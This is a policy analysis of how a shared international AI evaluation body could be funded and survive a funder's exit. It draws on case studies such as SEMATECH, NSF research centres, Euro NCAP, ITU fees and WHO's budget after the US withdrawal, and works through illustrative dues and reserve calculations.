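Two institutes had to cut back when the Energy Department delayed their baseline funding. PowerAmerica, which works on electronics for power systems, had spent its baseline money by April 2021 and did not get a final new award until late 2024. It used its reserves to continue existing projects, but its staff fell from 12 to four, and its project spending fell from $19 million in 2019 to less than $4 million in 2023. IACMI went more than a year without an award and had to cut projects, even though it had about $20 million left over and found other income. Both institutes survived until the department's money came back, so nobody knows how long they could have continued without it.

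In 2019, before most renewals, some institute representatives told GAO that if baseline funding ended, they expected to do more short-term research for private companies and have more foreign members. One said its institute might close. Defense officials thought many members would stay only if the government did. The institutes had an obvious reason to make the loss of funding sound serious, and most of their predictions remain untested because of the renewals.

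### Engineering Research Centers

NSF has funded Engineering Research Centers since 1985. Each centre brings together companies that pay to be members and university researchers from several fields. NSF supplies a third to a half of a centre's money for ten or eleven years, with cuts in the last two. The centre then "graduates" and the NSF funding stops. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) surveyed the first 33 graduates.

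Of these, 27 (82 per cent) still existed, but more than 80 per cent of the graduates reported less money than before. The surviving centres had a median of about $2 million a year. The average was about $6 million because a few had grown enormously, one of them to $50 million. Two were down to one or two professors each. The survivors therefore range from thriving institutes to small research groups that have kept their names.

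The 82 per cent also leaves out centres that never graduated. NSF had funded 54 centres by 2009, of which 33 had graduated and 15 were still receiving money. If the other six closed early, the survival rate falls to 27 out of 39, or 69 per cent. The ERC Association's more recent *Status of ERCs by Year* found that about 78 per cent of 54 graduates were still running in August 2024. NSF had funded 80 centres by then, but the remaining 26 can't all be counted as failures because some were too new to have graduated.

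Centres that kept up their income drew on industry, other federal agencies, states and their universities. Records of the graduates' income are patchy, but in a 2005 survey that Williams and Lewis cite, seven of the eight graduates that responded got most of their support from sources other than industry or universities, which suggests government grants. Host universities also gave many survivors $50,000 to $1 million a year, as well as laboratories and equipment. A university normally employs its professors whether or not a centre succeeds, so a centre can shrink without losing all its experts. An independent evaluation body would have to keep paying its 60 staff or let them go.

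As centres relied more on industry, most did more short-term, applied research, and their leaders spent more time raising money. Companies valued long-term research but generally wouldn't pay for it. At graduation, two-thirds of the centres planned to close their outreach programmes, including work with schools. But only a few reported doing less fundamental research across disciplines, so the change was smaller than the directors' complaints about industry might suggest.

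An earlier study by SRI International, a research organisation, suggested that strong industrial support could make it harder for a centre to keep its original character.

The centres also lost prestige when NSF left. Companies asked why NSF was abandoning research that was supposed to be so good, and some of their representatives found it harder to justify the membership fees to their employers. An AI evaluator might gain prestige instead, because giving up a developer's subsidy should make its findings more credible.

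Williams and Lewis also compared the centres' plans. Eight of the ten most successful graduates had planned to continue as the same kind of centre, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. This may show that centres do better when they stick to what they do well, or equally that centres with poor prospects had to try something else. The survey was retrospective, and they had limited information about the less successful centres.

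### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is the closest of the four to a shared AI evaluation body, because governments founded it to work together on AI. Canada and France led its creation, and it started in June 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, hosted its small secretariat.

Two expert centres supported most of GPAI's projects, and they relied on their host governments for funding. Canada and Quebec promised about C$15 million over five years for the centre in Montreal. France supported the one in Paris through Inria, its national computer science institute. Japan later added a third centre, in Tokyo. Other members could benefit from the projects without paying for a centre, a mild form of the free-rider problem.

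In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in a single partnership of 44 countries that kept the GPAI name. GPAI's experts joined the OECD's own network of AI experts, and a permanent organisation with its own staff took over coordination. No known public accounts show how much each government paid before or after the merger, so GPAI is weaker evidence about funding than the other three cases. The merger also didn't guarantee stable funding, because the OECD's members pay assessed contributions towards its core budget, but voluntary contributions fund much of its other work.

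The International Network could similarly move into an existing organisation, such as the OECD, if its members ever want a common budget. The OECD already knows how to collect dues and employ international staff, which a new body would need years to learn. But it takes most decisions by consensus, so an evaluation unit there would need the right to publish without member governments' approval. Otherwise, a government could hold up a finding about a domestic developer.

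### What the cases have in common

Replacement money came mostly from other public funders or from the original one again. SEMATECH's state grants, Manufacturing USA's renewed awards and the research centres' government grants all kept institutions going. But a body isn't self-funding if it relies on grants that an official can decline to renew. PowerAmerica lost two-thirds of its staff while the paperwork was delayed, even though it had willing members and a sponsor that eventually wanted to continue.

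Sponsors often moved their own deadlines, as Gavi did with vaccines. Federal support for SEMATECH lasted nine years instead of five, and most Manufacturing USA institutes got new awards. NSF was stricter, giving second awards to only three of the nine research centres that applied. Later centres saw this and started planning earlier for the end of NSF funding. All six graduates that had closed by 2010 came from the first four groups of centres, many of which had spent their last years trying to win another award. But those groups had also had the most time to fail, so the firm deadline may explain only part of the later centres' better survival.

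The work tended to shift towards what the next payer wanted. SEMATECH's members wanted an advantage over non-members, companies supporting the research centres wanted quick results, and federal agencies wanted Defense institutes to carry out particular projects. Work that also benefited non-payers, such as the research centres' outreach and SEMATECH's help for the wider industry, was most at risk. The equivalent work at an evaluation body would be publishing test methods, repeating other people's tests and training staff from poorer countries. Agreed dues should therefore cover these tasks first, with grants and customers paying for optional projects.

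Four cases are too few to estimate a new AI body's chance of survival. They cover dozens of institutes and centres, but those within a programme share a sponsor and its rules, so they are not independent tests. Three of the four are American programmes that supported research in industries or universities that were already wealthy.

Survivorship bias makes shared institutions look more likely to outlast their sponsors than they are. An institution that lasts ten years leaves annual reports, audits and former directors to interview, while one that collapses after two may leave almost nothing. Researchers looking for institutions that outlived a sponsor will therefore find more successes than failures. The 82 per cent figure for the research centres has a smaller version of this bias, because a centre counted as a graduate only after keeping NSF's support for about a decade.

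### When the members are being judged

SEMATECH's members wanted its research to succeed, and a better manufacturing process helped all of them. AI developers, however, have a reason to want lenient evaluations. If their money replaced a departing sponsor's, the same drift towards paying members' wishes would do much more damage. Short-term research is still useful to somebody, but a lenient safety test can be worse than no test, because people may trust a dangerous model they would otherwise have treated with caution.

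An evaluation body could keep all its published standards while spending more of its time on private checks that help developers improve their products. This drift might be hard to notice, and the risk of it grows if the body sells tests. Unlike SEMATECH, which could reasonably keep some results for its members, an evaluation body could not keep its warnings private.

A developer could leave a shared evaluation body over a single damaging report, whereas Intel left SEMATECH because it thought it could do better elsewhere. A two-year notice rule like SEMATECH's would soften the loss of the developer's money, but it would also have to cover access to the developer's models.

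Governments are more like SEMATECH's members, since they rely on the results and usually want them to be accurate, except when they want to protect the developer being tested. The evidence from these cases therefore applies better to a body whose funding governments take over than to one whose funding passes from one group of developers to another. Replacing a developer's subsidy with government funding should also count as progress for an AI evaluator, because it would remove the worst conflict of interest, whereas Manufacturing USA only replaced one federal payment with another and did not meet its original aim of independence.

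Another option is permanent public funding for part of the budget. Germany's Fraunhofer applied research institutes get about a third of their money as base funding from the government and the rest from contracts with companies and public bodies. Nobody expects them to become self-sustaining, though an institute that runs a deficit for several years can close. The formula gives more base funding to institutes that bring in more outside money, which GAO described as an incentive to win contracts from industry. That incentive makes sense for research meant for companies. An AI evaluation body could copy the permanent base funding, but it should leave out the bonus, which would reward it for pleasing the developers it tests.

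## How much can an evaluation body earn from its services?

An evaluation body could probably earn about a tenth of its core costs without selling anything to the developers it tests. Selling tests to those developers would bring in more, but only a law would make that income dependable. Some of the body's most valuable work has no buyer.

### What a body could sell

| Service | Likely buyers | Main difficulty |
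|---|---|---|
| Tests of new models | Developers | The buyer wants a good result |
| Certificates | Developers and firms that build products on their models | A certificate is out of date once the model changes |
| Private reports | Developers and large business users | The public may never see the findings |
| Training | Governments and other evaluators | Teaching takes specialists away from testing |
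| Software licences | Companies and other evaluators | Free tools already exist, such as the British institute's Inspect |
| Membership tiers | Companies | Members that pay more may expect more influence |

Membership tiers already exist in AI testing. MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, charges companies to join, and its members include chip makers whose products the benchmarks compare. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which maintains free testing tools, gives its top-tier members a say in strategy. An evaluation body could safely sell members technical support or workshop places, but not a vote on what it tests.

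Basic research on test methods is much harder to sell, because it helps every evaluator, including those that paid nothing. A developer that has just had a serious incident has little reason to buy an inquiry that might embarrass it. Public warnings have to reach everyone at once, so an evaluation body shouldn't sell early access to them. Investors might pay for a day's notice, but they could trade on it while users were still at risk.

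If fees also have to fund work that has no buyer, the body must charge more than its services cost. Suppose services cost $16 million of the example body's $40 million budget, and work without a buyer costs the other $24 million. To break even on fees alone, the body would have to charge 2.5 times what the services cost. A rival that provided only the services could charge 60 per cent less.

### What existing bodies earn

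The table shows where three international bodies got their income in 2024.

| Body | Membership fees or dues | Sales and service fees | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO (standards) | 45.4% | 44.0% | 10.6% |
| ITU (telecommunications) | 70.9% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| IEA (school testing) | 1.8% | 97.8%, including subsidies | 0.4% |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) earns about 44% of its income from selling standards. According to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, it received 14.9 million Swiss francs in royalties from members that sell its standards and 7.0 million from its own sales, out of a total income of 49.9 million. ISO has more than 25,000 standards and related documents to sell, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to produce. It doesn't certify companies, so they can't pay it for a favorable verdict. An AI evaluation body could sell manuals in the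 same way, but it would have to keep its best test questions secret because developers could train models on them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) depends much more on dues. ITU's *Financial Operating Report and Audited Financial Statements for the Financial Year 2024* (2025) shows revenue of 19.2 million Swiss francs from publications and 7.6 million from satellite filing fees, out of a total of 184.7 million. Even the publication sales are partly compulsory, because international radio rules require many ships to carry some of the publications.

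The IEA, which compares school systems through studies such as TIMSS and PIRLS, is more like a shared evaluation body. IEA (2025) reported income of $33.6 million for 2024, nearly all of it from participation fees and subsidies. The accounts combine the two, so they don't show how much came from fees. A country also has to take part in a school study to learn how its pupils did, whereas a government can learn about a dangerous AI model from a test that others paid for.

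Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, is the most useful comparison for an evaluation body that sells tests. Its members are governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that each member sponsors at least one test a year and that manufacturers often ask for tests of their own models. The sponsor pays for the test, and Euro NCAP puts the cost of a full programme at several hundred thousand euros. It doesn't appear to publish how much of its income comes from manufacturers.

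Demand for these tests varies sharply from year to year. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026) counted 17 cars in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 108 in 2025. At an assumed €400,000 each, spending on tests would have risen from €6.8 million to €43.2 million in two years, though much of that would have paid for laboratories and cars to crash. An AI evaluator with permanent staff would struggle if its sales fell that quickly.

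### Curl's estimate and the break-even fee

Curl estimated that an international AI organisation could raise $10 million a year by auditing about 45 companies for about $200,000 each. The product is actually $9 million, or 22.5 per cent of the example body's budget. To cover the whole budget, each company would have to pay:

$40 million ÷ 45 = about $890,000

The 45 companies are those Curl thought could afford to build their own general-purpose models. Far fewer build the most advanced models, and the required fee rises quickly as the number of customers falls.

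| Paying developers | Income at $200,000 each | Share of $40 million | Fee needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $9 million | 22.5% | $890,000 |
| 20 | $4 million | 10% | $2 million |
| 10 | $2 million | 5% | $4 million |

Large developers could afford any of these fees. Curl noted that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It is less safe to assume that all 45 would buy an audit, and Curl's estimate depends on governments passing laws that require one.

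Without such laws, developers could look for cheaper alternatives. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data, starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions no fee. The programme could take away customers who mainly want a credible score, though it doesn't replace a full safety evaluation.

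Curl's proposed fee also looks low for a thorough test of a frontier model. METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, twice that fee, excluding salaries.

If the audits are part of the body's core work, the whole fee helps to pay for the $40 million budget, but if they are extra work, only the profit does. If each extra audit cost $120,000 to carry out, Curl's $9 million would leave $3.6 million after those costs, or 9 per cent of core costs, and the break-even fee for 45 companies would rise to about $1.01 million.

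Charging per release instead of per company would lower the price of each test. Ten developers with four releases a year each could pay $1 million per release. But the body's income would depend on release schedules, and a developer could save money by calling a new model a minor update.

### Why a lenient test can be worth more than a cheap one

A developer buying a test has a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, just as a bond issuer paying for a credit rating has a reason to prefer a lenient agency. Leniency can easily be worth more to the developer than the fee. Suppose a failed test would cost a developer $20 million in delays and lost sales, and a strict evaluator would fail its model 40 per cent of the time and a lenient one 10 per cent. The expected loss is $8 million with the strict evaluator and $2 million with the lenient one. If the lenient evaluator charged $1 million, the strict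 one would lose the customer even if it charged nothing.

Rival evaluators can compete on leniency without being dishonest, for example by defining failure more narrowly or giving a developer more chances to fix a problem before the official attempt.

Euro NCAP limits this by setting the tests and ratings centrally. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) normally lets the sponsor choose the laboratory, but a laboratory can't test the same make more than three times in a row. The cars must come from normal production, and Euro NCAP requires a new test if it finds prototype parts. If a manufacturer's new model still has no rating six months after the first cars are registered, a member can take over as sponsor, so a carmaker can't keep a bad car unrated just by refusing to pay.

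Manufacturers can still choose when to buy tests. Euro NCAP attributed its record number of tests in 2025 partly to its announcement of tougher rules for 2026, so some manufacturers evidently wanted ratings under the old rules. However, 70 per cent of cars got five stars in 2025, compared with 82 per cent in 2023, so the extra business did not bring a higher share of top ratings. This comparison is weak because Euro NCAP rated only 17 cars in 2023 and the mix of models also changed.

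An AI evaluation body could copy the central scoring and the limit on repeat visits to one laboratory. It would find it harder to copy the members' right to take over a test. Euro NCAP can get a car anonymously from a dealer, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, and the developer's terms of use may restrict tests even after release.

### Fixed prices

A published price prevents bargaining over the fee, but a developer can still choose a lenient evaluator at that price. Fixed prices can also fall behind costs, as the ITU's satellite fees did.

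Governments file plans for satellite networks with ITU, which charges for examining them. Under ITU's rules, the fees should cover the full cost. They covered 58 per cent in 2023, when ITU invoiced 11.2 million francs against costs of 19.4 million, according to ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2025). By 2025 they covered only 35 per cent, or 8.0 million out of 23.2 million, according to ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2026). Filings had become more numerous and complex, and more of them were for types of satellite system with generally lower fees. Members' ordinary dues covered the gap.

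Members also disagree about what the full cost is. ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026) proposed a new method that puts it at 15.8 million francs, including 3.0 million in overheads. Russia, Armenia and Belarus want to exclude overheads from what satellite operators pay, according to ITU's *Improvement of cost recovery mechanism for satellite network filings* (2026). The allowance of one free filing a year for each member has also caused trouble, because members with several filings can use it on the most expensive one.

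ITU approved a temporary fee increase for 2026 and 2027, and plans a new system for 2028. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) includes 14.5 million francs from satellite fees in 2026, about 80 per cent more than ITU invoiced in 2025. An AI body would need to update its prices much sooner, because a test of a new model can cost far more than the same test did a year earlier. Its rules could raise fees automatically as computing and staff costs rise, so that members with large AI industries couldn't keep fees low by delaying a vote.

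### Compulsory tests and a separate commercial arm

Compulsory testing would guarantee customers, but developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator unless the law named a single evaluator or had someone else assign one. If the law also fixed the fee, the payment would work much like a levy.

A single evaluator could become slow because its customers would have no alternative. In early 2026, the ITU was taking 14 months to process some satellite requests that should take four under its rules. A hiring freeze had left it short of staff, and it had not yet invoiced about 3.8 million francs in fees for more than 190 requests from 2025. An AI body that cut staff to save money could lose fee income in the same way, while developers released models without waiting for it.

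Another remedy is to put paid work in a separate commercial arm. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical products, does something similar in its accounts, reporting its standards work separately from its four systems for checking whether products, services and people meet standards. Separate accounts would let an AI body's members see whether paid work was making a profit or using up their dues.

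But separate accounts don't remove the conflict of interest if the parent body needs the profits. If a commercial arm supplied $10 million of the example body's $40 million, the body's directors would worry about offending the arm's largest customers. The arm would also need its own staff, because otherwise the same people could advise a developer and then judge its model. Separation works best for training and software, where a customer gains little from a favourable finding.

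### Payment by insurers and buyers

Insurers and business users of AI have better reasons than developers to want an accurate test, because they lose money if a model is worse than it looks. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that insurers could make an audit a condition of covering a company that relies on AI. Large customers could demand audits before buying a model, and investors could demand them before funding a developer. But the developer may still be the one paying for the audit, and if the insurer or customer accepts any auditor the developer hires, the developer can shop for a lenient one.

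It would be safer for insurers or buyers to choose and pay the evaluator. The International Testing Agency is a partial example from sport. Sports organisations pay it to run anti-doping programmes, so the athletes it tests are not its customers. But a sports organisation may also want to avoid a scandal involving its stars, so this arrangement doesn't remove every incentive to prefer favourable results. ITA (2026) reported 31.0 million francs in service and recharged fees for 2025. The agency ended the year with equity of only 500,000 francs, equal to about six days of that fee income, so it had little money of its own to cover the loss of a large client.

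Insurers' financial interest is also limited to what they might have to pay. If a policy covers up to $100 million and an AI accident causes $5 billion of damage, the insurer pays only 2 per cent of it. Insurers may therefore spend heavily on testing for common business losses but very little on testing for catastrophes. An insurer that pays for a good test also has a reason to keep the results from its competitors.

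Selling reports to businesses also runs into the free-rider problem. A thousand companies paying $10,000 each would raise $10 million, but each would rather read a report the others had paid for. They might pay for private advice on their own uses of AI, such as whether a model gives safe answers to a hospital's patients. That work could fund some specialist staff and still not cover general tests of dangerous capabilities.

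### A cautious budget for earned income

An evaluation body could earn income without selling anything to developers. Suppose 100 companies that build no frontier models pay $25,000 each for membership, 200 officials pay $5,000 each for training, and 100 business users pay $20,000 each for reports. These hypothetical sales would total $5.5 million. If providing the services cost 30 per cent of that, the body would keep $3.85 million, or just under 10 per cent of its core costs.

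Legally required tests could add Curl's $9 million if all 45 companies paid and the work was already part of the core budget. Together, the two sources would cover about 32 per cent of core costs, and governments would pay the remaining $27.15 million. Until a law requiring the tests is in force, the members should set their dues without counting on the $9 million.

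## What happens when a funder leaves?

An evaluation body that loses a funder has to replace the money or do less work. The damage depends mainly on what the money paid for and how quickly others can cover the gap. In January 2025 the United States, the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), announced that it was leaving. WHO was due to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, even though its other members had agreed to pay more.

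### Four kinds of withdrawal

| Kind | What the funder does | What the body loses | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal exit | Ends its membership | All future dues, and often voluntary gifts too | The notice period, if the founding agreement has one |
| Non-payment | Stays a member but doesn't pay | The current year's dues | Little or none |
| Cut in voluntary money | Gives less, or nothing | Whatever the gift paid for | Little or none |
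| End of in-kind support | Stops supplying credits, staff or model access | The ability to run certain tests | Little or none |

A funder can do several of these at once. The United States gave WHO notice of withdrawal, left its dues unpaid and ended voluntary gifts. Germany stayed in WHO but halved its contribution, according to People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health campaigners.

Model access remains the hardest kind of support to replace. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can still limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

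### Why a threat can be enough

A funder can influence a body without leaving, because the body's directors know what they would lose if it left. Curl reports that some observers thought WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. This is a suspicion, and WHO officials could have hesitated for other reasons, such as thin early evidence.

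In February 2026 WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its executive board that he wanted a WHO "that's no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). He was also asking for higher dues, so he had a reason to describe the problem strongly.

A funder probably gets more leverage from a dollar of voluntary money than from a dollar of dues. A donor can trim a gift a little, wait for the body to respond and then restore it, but a member can't do the same with its dues without breaking an obligation or giving up its seat.

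### How WHO came to depend on donors

In 1950, voluntary contributions made up 20 per cent of WHO's budget. By 2017 they made up 80 per cent, and most were earmarked, as Tedros reminded members in May 2026. *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, a post from the think tank Center for Global Development, puts the most tightly restricted kind at 91 per cent of voluntary contributions.

WHO members' dues covered only 16 per cent of the approved budget in 2020–21, according to WHO (2025). In 2022, members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. The first increase, of 20 per cent, came with the 2024–25 budget, before the United States announced its withdrawal.

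### What the American exit cost

The United States had to give a year's notice before leaving WHO, but much of its voluntary funding stopped at once. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) shows that the announcement immediately ended agreements with $259 million unspent. WHO also stopped expecting the American dues for 2024 and 2025, which cut its expected dues for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million. Together, these losses came to about $520 million.

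Earmarking made the loss harder to absorb. In March 2025, WHO had or expected 96 per cent of its base budget, which excludes emergency appeals and polio. That left a gap of $210 million, but WHO was $317 million short on salaries because it couldn't move earmarked money to unfunded posts. Its work on access to health care had 108 per cent of its approved budget, while its work on protecting people from health emergencies had 62 per cent.

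WHO first restricted travel and purchasing, renegotiated contracts and did not replace retiring staff. It expected these measures to save about $148 million in 2025. Members then approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, 21 per cent below the planned $5.3 billion and about 15 per cent below the previous one. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 staff had left by 13 March 2026, 1,232 of them because WHO had abolished their posts.

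The fund that pays for WHO's first response to an outbreak had fallen below $20 million by May, against a target of $100 million, and a new Ebola outbreak had begun. Many other donors had also cut back, so the American exit wasn't the only cause of WHO's trouble.

WHO's finances have improved since then. It had about 85 per cent of the money for its 2026–27 core budget in February, according to UN News (2026), and 90 per cent in May. Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026) reported in October that WHO had secured 95 per cent of what it needed, though for a much smaller budget than it had planned.

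Tedros also said in October that WHO's reserves were double their level when he took office. The Center for Global Development noted that WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 against revenue of $3.1 billion and was still drawing on its reserves. Both can be true, since reserves are meant to cover sudden shortfalls and can still be above their earlier level while WHO draws on them.

### How much the higher dues helped

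In May 2025 members approved a second 20 per cent increase, worth about $90 million a year according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Tedros has said that WHO would be in a far worse position without the increases, and a rough calculation supports this. Members other than the United States owed $887 million for 2024–25. They would have owed about $739 million without the first increase and owe about $1,064 million after the second, so the two increases add about $325 million to their dues for each two-year budget. That is more than the $261 million in lost American dues, but well short of the $520 million total.

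Members also have to pay what they owe. Sassmannshausen reported that WHO was collecting only about 70 per cent of its dues, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025. That sum probably includes the American debt.

Dues of $1,064 million would cover about a quarter of the base budget. Two more increases of 20 per cent would raise that share to about 36 per cent if the budget stayed the same size. For dues to cover half by 2030–31, members would have to approve two increases of about 40 per cent. They vote on the next increase in May 2027. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, wants dues to cover more than half and says the cost is "not a big number", according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*. By this calculation, the cost would be roughly another $500 million a year across all members.

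A target set as a share of the budget is also flawed, because the share rises whenever the rest of the budget shrinks. WHO could therefore get closer to 50 per cent by losing more donors. The self-funding ratio avoids this problem by measuring income against the cost of the core work.

WHO is much larger than a 60-person evaluator and has more places to cut spending. The United States also didn't supply what WHO examines. In AI, the largest contributor may be the country where most developers are based, so if it left, the body could lose access to models as well as money.

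### Members that can't pay and members that won't

During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes. Curl describes how CERN negotiated a new payment plan and temporarily suspended the fees, so that Greece could keep its institutes going and remain a member. Such flexibility requires financial reserves, and it costs much less to offer to a small contributor than to a large one.

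Under the UN charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the total of its dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. Lebanon lost its vote in 2023. The threshold lets large payers build up large debts. If the example evaluation body copied it, a government with dues of $10 million a year could owe almost $20 million, nearly half the body's annual budget, and still vote.

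WHO can also suspend votes, and its 2026 assembly showed that the penalty works on members that are able to pay. Iran paid enough of its debt to keep its vote, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Nine other countries had already lost theirs, including Somalia, Sudan and Yemen, where war or poverty is a likelier reason for the debt than unwillingness to pay.

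The penalty has had no visible effect on the United States. When it joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it paid what it owed for the current year. It left owing $278 million, and the State Department said it would pay nothing before the withdrawal, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. WHO still treats the country as a member. The other members agreed to suspend its vote from May 2027 if it hasn't paid, but a government that wants to leave has little reason to care about losing its vote.

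An evaluation body needs both leniency and penalties for members that fall behind on their payments. It could offer a member in a real financial crisis a payment plan with an end date, as CERN did, and suspend the vote of any other member once it is a year behind. Neither measure would recover money from a rich government that has decided to leave, so the body must also be able to survive without that money.

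### A government that stayed but changed what it paid for

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Joe Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk reported that he complained that the government had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

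The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and became the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The article also said the centre would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. These are serious dangers, but the new focus leaves less room for risks that nobody has demonstrated yet.

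The centre's budget barely changed from the $10 million that Curl gave for 2024. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre therefore had no guaranteed minimum. In November 2026, Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Sexton gives a higher figure of $15 million. If the cost of evaluating a model keeps rising, even a constant budget will pay for less testing each year.

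Congress may provide more. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

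By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The Associated Press did not identify any finding that officials had changed.

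The budget alone would not have shown any of this. A shared body's founding agreement could protect its mandate by listing the body's core tests and its duty to publish, and by letting members change either only if a large majority of them agree. No single government could then rewrite the mandate, though it could still press the others to.

The United States also belongs to the International Network, which dropped "safety" from its name six months after the American institute did. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the change to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous measurement. It isn't known whether the US government asked for it.

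### If the largest of eight governments left

The eight governments in the earlier example share a $40 million budget, and government A pays 25 per cent of it. If A leaves, the body loses $10 million a year. To keep the budget at $40 million, the other seven have to pay $40 million instead of $30 million, so their dues rise by a third:

10 ÷ 30 = 33 per cent

This calculation assumes the members drop their 25 per cent ceiling, because B's share would rise from just under 25 per cent to 33 per cent. If they keep the ceiling, B pays almost nothing extra and the dues of C to G rise by about 51 per cent. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

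| Government | Before A leaves | After, without the ceiling | After, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.9 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| F | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| G | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| H | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **30.0** | **40.0** | **40.0** |

A ceiling meant to limit one rich member's dues would thus protect the next-richest member at the worst time, just after a funder has left. The founding agreement should specify whether the ceiling still applies after an exit, because by then B will have a strong reason to defend it.

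The members could cut the work instead. The body can't easily reduce the $9 million a year it spends on secure facilities and administration. Losing a quarter of its income would therefore force it to cut spending on staff and computing from $31 million to $21 million. If it cut both in proportion, it would go from 60 staff to about 41 and do almost a third less testing.

A reserve would give the members time to decide. To cover the whole gap for one year and half of it for a second, the body needs:

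$10 million + $5 million = $15 million

The other members' dues would stay the same in the first year, rise by a sixth in the second and reach the full one-third increase in the third. It is much easier to ask a finance ministry for this than for an immediate rise of a third.

A 5 per cent surcharge on everyone's dues would raise $2 million a year, so the body would need seven and a half years to build this $15 million reserve. To provide the same protection as the budget grows, the reserve would have to rise to about $32 million by the end of the eight-year schedule, when the budget reaches $85.7 million. If A and B left together, $15 million would last only about nine months.

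### Measuring dependence on a few funders

A concentration index shows how far a body depends on its largest funders. It adds up the squares of their shares, so large funders count for much more than small ones. For the eight governments, it is:

0.25² + 0.249² + 0.149² + 0.124² + 0.099² + 0.075² + 0.044² + 0.01² = about 0.18

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, here 5.6. If the governments paid by income alone, with no ceiling or floor, the index would be 0.24, equivalent to 4.2 equal funders. If a single developer paid 80 per cent of the budget and the eight governments split the rest in the same proportions, the index would be 0.65, equivalent to about 1.5 equal funders.

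The index treats funders' decisions as independent. Two close allies might leave together, and a company and its founder's charity might stop giving for the same reason, so the body should count such pairs as one funder. The index also leaves out help that has no price, such as model access, and does not distinguish dues a government owes from gifts it can stop at any time.

### Which safeguards are worth having

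The most valuable safeguard is to cover core costs without voluntary contributions, as Curl recommends, and to use those contributions only for extras such as one-off reports. The International Organization for Migration is far from doing this, since 95 per cent of its 2024 budget came from voluntary contributions.

An evaluator that starts on developer subsidy is also vulnerable to a funder leaving, but it can choose what dues pay for first. In the eight-year example, governments initially pay $8 million a year in dues, enough to employ about 23 of the 60 staff. If dues pay for permanent staff and the developers' money pays for optional projects, the evaluator will have to end projects when a developer leaves early, but it won't have to lay off permanent staff.

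Notice periods are useful only if the departing member keeps paying. The United States gave WHO a full year's notice but didn't pay its dues for either year. A deposit would be more reliable: each government could pay an extra year's dues when it joined and lose the money if it left without paying its bills. A's deposit would cover the first year's gap, which is two-thirds of what the $15 million reserve would have to cover. But governments might object to paying double in their first year.

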